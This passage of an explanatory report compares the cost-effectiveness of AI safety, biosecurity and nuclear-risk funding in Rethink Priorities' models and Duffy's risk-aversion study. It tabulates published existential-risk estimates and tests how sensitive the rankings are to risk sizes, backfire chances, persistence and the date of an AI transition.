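| 3 | 90% | 55% | 0.5–5 | 0.8 | 88 |
| 4 | 90% | 90% | 0.5–5 | 1.6 | 188 |
| 7 | 90% | 90% | 5–15 | 7.2 | 844 |
| 9 | 20% | 55% | 50–150 | 6.9 | 806 |
| 11 | 90% | 90% | 500–1,000 | 567 | 67,125 |

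One can check most of these results by hand. Eight billion people over 150 years live 1.2 trillion life-years, and one basis point of that is 120 million. A project that removes one basis point of risk per billion dollars therefore averts about 120 DALYs per $1,000. One that removes 1.5 basis points averts about 180, roughly ten times as many as malaria nets. Duffy gives the same threshold for beating nets by a factor of ten.

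Campaigns for cage-free hens avert 1,132 DALYs per $1,000 if one accepts Rethink Priorities' estimates of how much hens can suffer, and 73 if one uses much lower estimates. At the higher figure, only scenario 11 is more than ten times as cost-effective as the campaigns. Duffy considers that scenario implausible because it assumes reductions in risk far larger than even optimistic researchers expect. Scenario 11 is about 3,500 times as cost-effective as nets, although Clatterbuck said in a talk that even the most favourable scenarios are only two orders of magnitude more cost-effective than nets.

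Scenarios 1 and 4 assume the same range of risk reduction, in basis points, if the project succeeds. Their expected reductions differ by a factor of about ten (0.15 and 1.6, before rounding), almost entirely because the projects have different chances of having an effect and of backfiring. The study's assumptions about backfire are still lenient, since every project is good on average and a typical failure never does more harm than a success does good.

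Risk aversion matters most for projects that are likely to backfire. Suppose a harmful effect is half as large as a good one, and a donor counts harm three times as heavily as benefit. A project whose effects are good 90% of the time scores 0.9 − 0.1 × 0.5 × 3, or 0.75. If its effects are good only 55% of the time, it scores 0.55 − 0.45 × 0.5 × 3, or −0.125, and the donor would rather do nothing.

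Duffy's formal models give a similar result. Scenarios 7 and 9 have almost the same expected value, but scenario 9 is unlikely to succeed and has a high risk of backfiring. Under one model of mild aversion to making no difference or doing harm, scenario 7 keeps a score of about 100 per $1,000, while scenario 9 falls to about −500. A second model gives scenario 7 a slightly negative score too, which does not fit Duffy's summary that such projects keep a positive value under a small amount of this risk aversion. Donors who mainly want to avoid the worst outcomes, such as extinction, rate the two scenarios about equally. If they also strongly dislike uncertain odds, scenario 9's score becomes negative again.

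None of the scenarios represents a particular cause, so the study does not show whether a cautious donor should prefer AI, biosecurity or nuclear work. Clatterbuck's tentative examples suggest that projects within a cause differ as much as the causes do. In biosecurity, masks look safe, rapid vaccine platforms might help people engineer viruses, and hunting for dangerous viruses could lead to disaster if the findings are misused. In AI, governance and evaluations look fairly safe, a pause looks riskier because it might let less careful developers get ahead, and building new agentic capabilities looks worst.

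The 2026 model scores whole funds, and scepticism about the best outcomes lowers the AI fund's score most. Under the upside-sceptical profile, outcomes up to the 97.5th percentile count fully, those at the 99th get 1% of their normal weight, and those from the 99.9th up get none. All three catastrophic-risk funds then have negative scores, and the AI fund's is about 50 times as negative as the other two. Even a risk-neutral donor with $100 million gives nothing to AI, $60 million to biosecurity and $40 million to nuclear work. Since the value of the future cancels when the funds are compared, the AI fund's low rank has to come from its estimated effect on risk per dollar. Its large possible losses suggest that the chance that its work increases risk is a major reason.

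### Published estimates of each risk

Aird (2020) collected published estimates of existential risk by cause in a public database, last updated in May 2020. The table gives the range of estimates for four risks, mostly over about a century.

| Risk | Lowest estimate | Oxford conference, 2008 (median, by 2100) | Ord, 2020 (by 2120) | Highest estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.05% | 5% | 10% | 50% |
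| Engineered pandemics | 0.0001% | 2% | 3% | 3% |
| Nuclear war | 0.005% | 1% | 0.1% | about 25% |
| Supervolcanoes | 0.00003% | no estimate | 0.01% | 0.01% |

The lowest estimate for AI, James Fodor's 0.05%, covers only one route to catastrophe, and Fodor asked readers not to take it very seriously. One could also put the lowest estimate at zero, because a 2015 report by Pamlin and Armstrong gives a range of 0–10%. The highest nuclear figure comes from a model by David Denkenberger, in which the risk of nuclear war reduces humanity's long-run potential by 0.29% a year, which compounds to about 25% over a century. This figure measures lost potential rather than extinction, and it relies on a survey that drew seven replies, including Denkenberger's own. Anders Sandberg's version of the same model gives 0.051% a year, or 5% a century.

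Aird warns that the estimates often measure slightly different things and are not independent, since many of the estimators had talked to each other or seen each other's numbers. Some estimators admit that their figures have little basis. Paul Christiano, for example, called a 10% estimate of the expected loss from misaligned AI "kind of a random number". The database also predates most of the recent progress in AI. A commenter on the CCM's launch post cited a later forecasting tournament in which superforecasters put the chance of human extinction by 2100 from all causes at 1% and experts put it at 6%.

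For ranking causes, the ratio between one person's estimates of two risks is more useful than either estimate alone. People who are pessimistic about AI tend to be pessimistic about pandemics too, so pairing one person's AI estimate with another's pandemic estimate exaggerates the disagreement. The ratio of AI risk to engineered pandemic risk is 3.3 in Ord's estimates, 2.5 in the conference's and 250 in Fodor's. Fodor's ratio is so high because he puts the pandemic risk at only 0.0002%.

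These ratios change if the risk period ends early. In the three-programme example, pandemic risk ends with the transition in year 20, so only about a fifth of a century's pandemic risk counts. AI's lead over biosecurity is then 12 to 1 with the conference's estimates, 18 to 1 with Ord's and about 1,250 to 1 with Fodor's. If the pandemic risk and the biosecurity programme both last the whole century, Ord's figures give a lead of only 3.6 to 1. The conference's and Ord's estimates differ more for nuclear work. With a transition in year 20, AI leads nuclear work by 24 to 1 using the conference's figures and by 555 to 1 using Ord's.

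Dividing the risk by cause is hard partly because the causes overlap. *Non-loss of control AGI-related catastrophes are out of control too*, a forum post, puts the chance of an AGI-related catastrophe at 12%. Half of that comes from routes other than losing control of the AI, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic that AI makes worse. A modeller could count all 12% as AI risk, or count 6% as AI risk and assign 3% each to pandemics and nuclear war. In the second case, AI's share is only twice that of either other cause, although the underlying risk is the same. It is better to ask which programmes could remove each part of the risk, and to credit both a biosecurity and an AI programme where either could help.

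Rethink Priorities warns that the 2026 model is sensitive to this division, and the March scores show why. Under a risk-neutral worldview, biosecurity scored only about 1% higher than nuclear work. The model gives each instalment to the fund with the highest score, so raising the nuclear share by even 2% would send the first grant to nuclear work instead. Putting AI first would take a much larger change, because the AI fund scored about a tenth as high. Rethink Priorities is also unsure how much of each risk particular projects can remove, and those estimates could plausibly be wrong by a factor of ten.

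### Comparing the inputs

The next table changes one input at a time in the three-programme example. The rows on date and persistence repeat earlier results for comparison.

| Input | Change | AI's lead over biosecurity |
|---|---|---|
| None | | 11 to 1 |
| Pandemic risk | Ten times as high (0.5% a year) | 1.1 to 1 |
| Pandemic risk | A tenth as high (0.005% a year) | 111 to 1 |
| AI risk at the transition | 1% | 1 to 1 |
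| AI risk at the transition | 50% | 100 to 1 |
| Share of AI risk removed | 0.1% | 1.1 to 1 |
| Success and backfire | AI as in Duffy's scenario 1, biosecurity as in scenario 4 | about 1 to 1 |
| Success and backfire | The reverse | about 120 to 1 |
| Date of the transition | Year 2 | 111 to 1 |
| Date of the transition | Year 5 | 44 to 1 |
| Date of the transition | Year 50 | 4 to 1 |
| Persistence | 10 years for both programmes | AI programme worth nothing |
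| Effective window for biosecurity | 100 years | 2 to 1 |
| Length of the future | A million years instead of 1,000 | 11 to 1 |

Most of these inputs multiply or divide the result, so a tenfold change in any one of them changes the lead about tenfold. Their importance therefore depends on how much reasonable people disagree about them.

By that measure, the sizes of the risks matter most, followed by the share of risk that a dollar removes. Published estimates of the risks differ by a factor of 1,000 for AI and 30,000 for engineered pandemics, and even the ratio between the two differs by a factor of 100 across estimators. Researchers estimate that effective projects reduce risk by 0.1 to 10 basis points per billion dollars, a factor of 100. Those figures already include the size of the risk, so multiplying them by the risk would count it twice.

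The date of the transition ranks third. Moving it from the end of 2027 to 2050, which covers much of the range of current forecasts, changes AI's lead by a factor of 24. The chances of success and backfire change that lead by a factor of about ten in Duffy's scenarios, but they are the only inputs that can also make a programme harmful. Persistence is the hardest to rank because it only scales the benefit of biosecurity work up or down, while a slightly shorter effect can reduce the value of AI work from full to none. For people who expect a late transition, persistence probably belongs near the top.

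When people disagree widely about a risk, the effect on the estimate of someone unsure who is right can be much smaller than the disagreement. Someone who gives equal odds to the highest and lowest estimates for engineered pandemics, 3% and 0.0001%, should use the average, about 1.5%. The biosecurity programme is then worth half as much as it would be at 3%, even though the two estimates differ by a factor of 30,000. Rethink Priorities found something similar with the CCM, where rare combinations of extreme inputs accounted for much of the expected value even for fairly ordinary projects. For a risk-neutral donor, the highest credible value of an input often matters more than the most likely one.

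The published estimates give little support for a pandemic risk high enough to put biosecurity level with AI. A yearly risk of 0.5% adds up to 39% over a century, and even the example's starting figure of 0.05% adds up to 4.9%, which is more than Ord's 3%. AI may have made engineered pandemics more likely since 2020, but probably not by a factor of ten or more. A stronger argument for ranking biosecurity first would be that it removes risk more cheaply, that the transition is far off, or that AI projects often backfire.

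Sampling each input independently, as the CCM does, can also distort the ranking. Suppose the extinction risk from AI is equally likely to be 19% or 1%, and the AI programme is equally likely to remove 1.9% or 0.1% of it. The averages are still 10% and 1%, and with independent inputs AI still leads biosecurity by 11 to 1. But the risk may be high because alignment is hard, which would also make the programme less effective. If the programme removes only 0.1% of the risk when the risk is 19%, and 1.9% when it is 1%, AI's lead drops to about 2 to 1. If the programme instead works best when the risk is high, for example because developers have neglected easy precautions, the lead rises to about 20 to 1. Each input has the same distribution in all three cases, so estimating the inputs separately would not reveal the difference, however carefully it was done.

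### Has anyone tested timelines separately?

No published sensitivity analysis of these models appears to isolate the effect of AI timelines. Muñoz Morán's report for Rethink Priorities varies persistence, the path of risk and the growth of value, but does not vary the date of an AI transition while holding total AI risk fixed. Duffy's study applies each risk reduction to cumulative risk over the whole period. Duffy lists this as a limitation, because timing and persistence probably matter, and hoped to add both in later work.

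The 2026 model still lacks a detailed published sensitivity analysis. In the comments on Rethink Priorities' launch post, Duffy promised a more detailed one soon, in response to a question about the weight on effects beyond 500 years. The methodology page still describes a more advanced analysis as work in progress. The closest thing to a published test is Davis's remark that a much higher AI discount made little difference to the allocation, but that discount did not include a date. According to its FAQ, the model uses single values rather than full probability distributions for most inputs.

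A useful test would run the model for transitions in, say, 2028, 2035, 2045 and 2060, with the same total AI risk each time, and report how much each catastrophic-risk fund receives. It would need to recalculate the biosecurity and nuclear estimates for every date. It should also include at least one run in which the effects of current AI safety work fade before the later dates, because otherwise the results would overstate the value of that work under long timelines.
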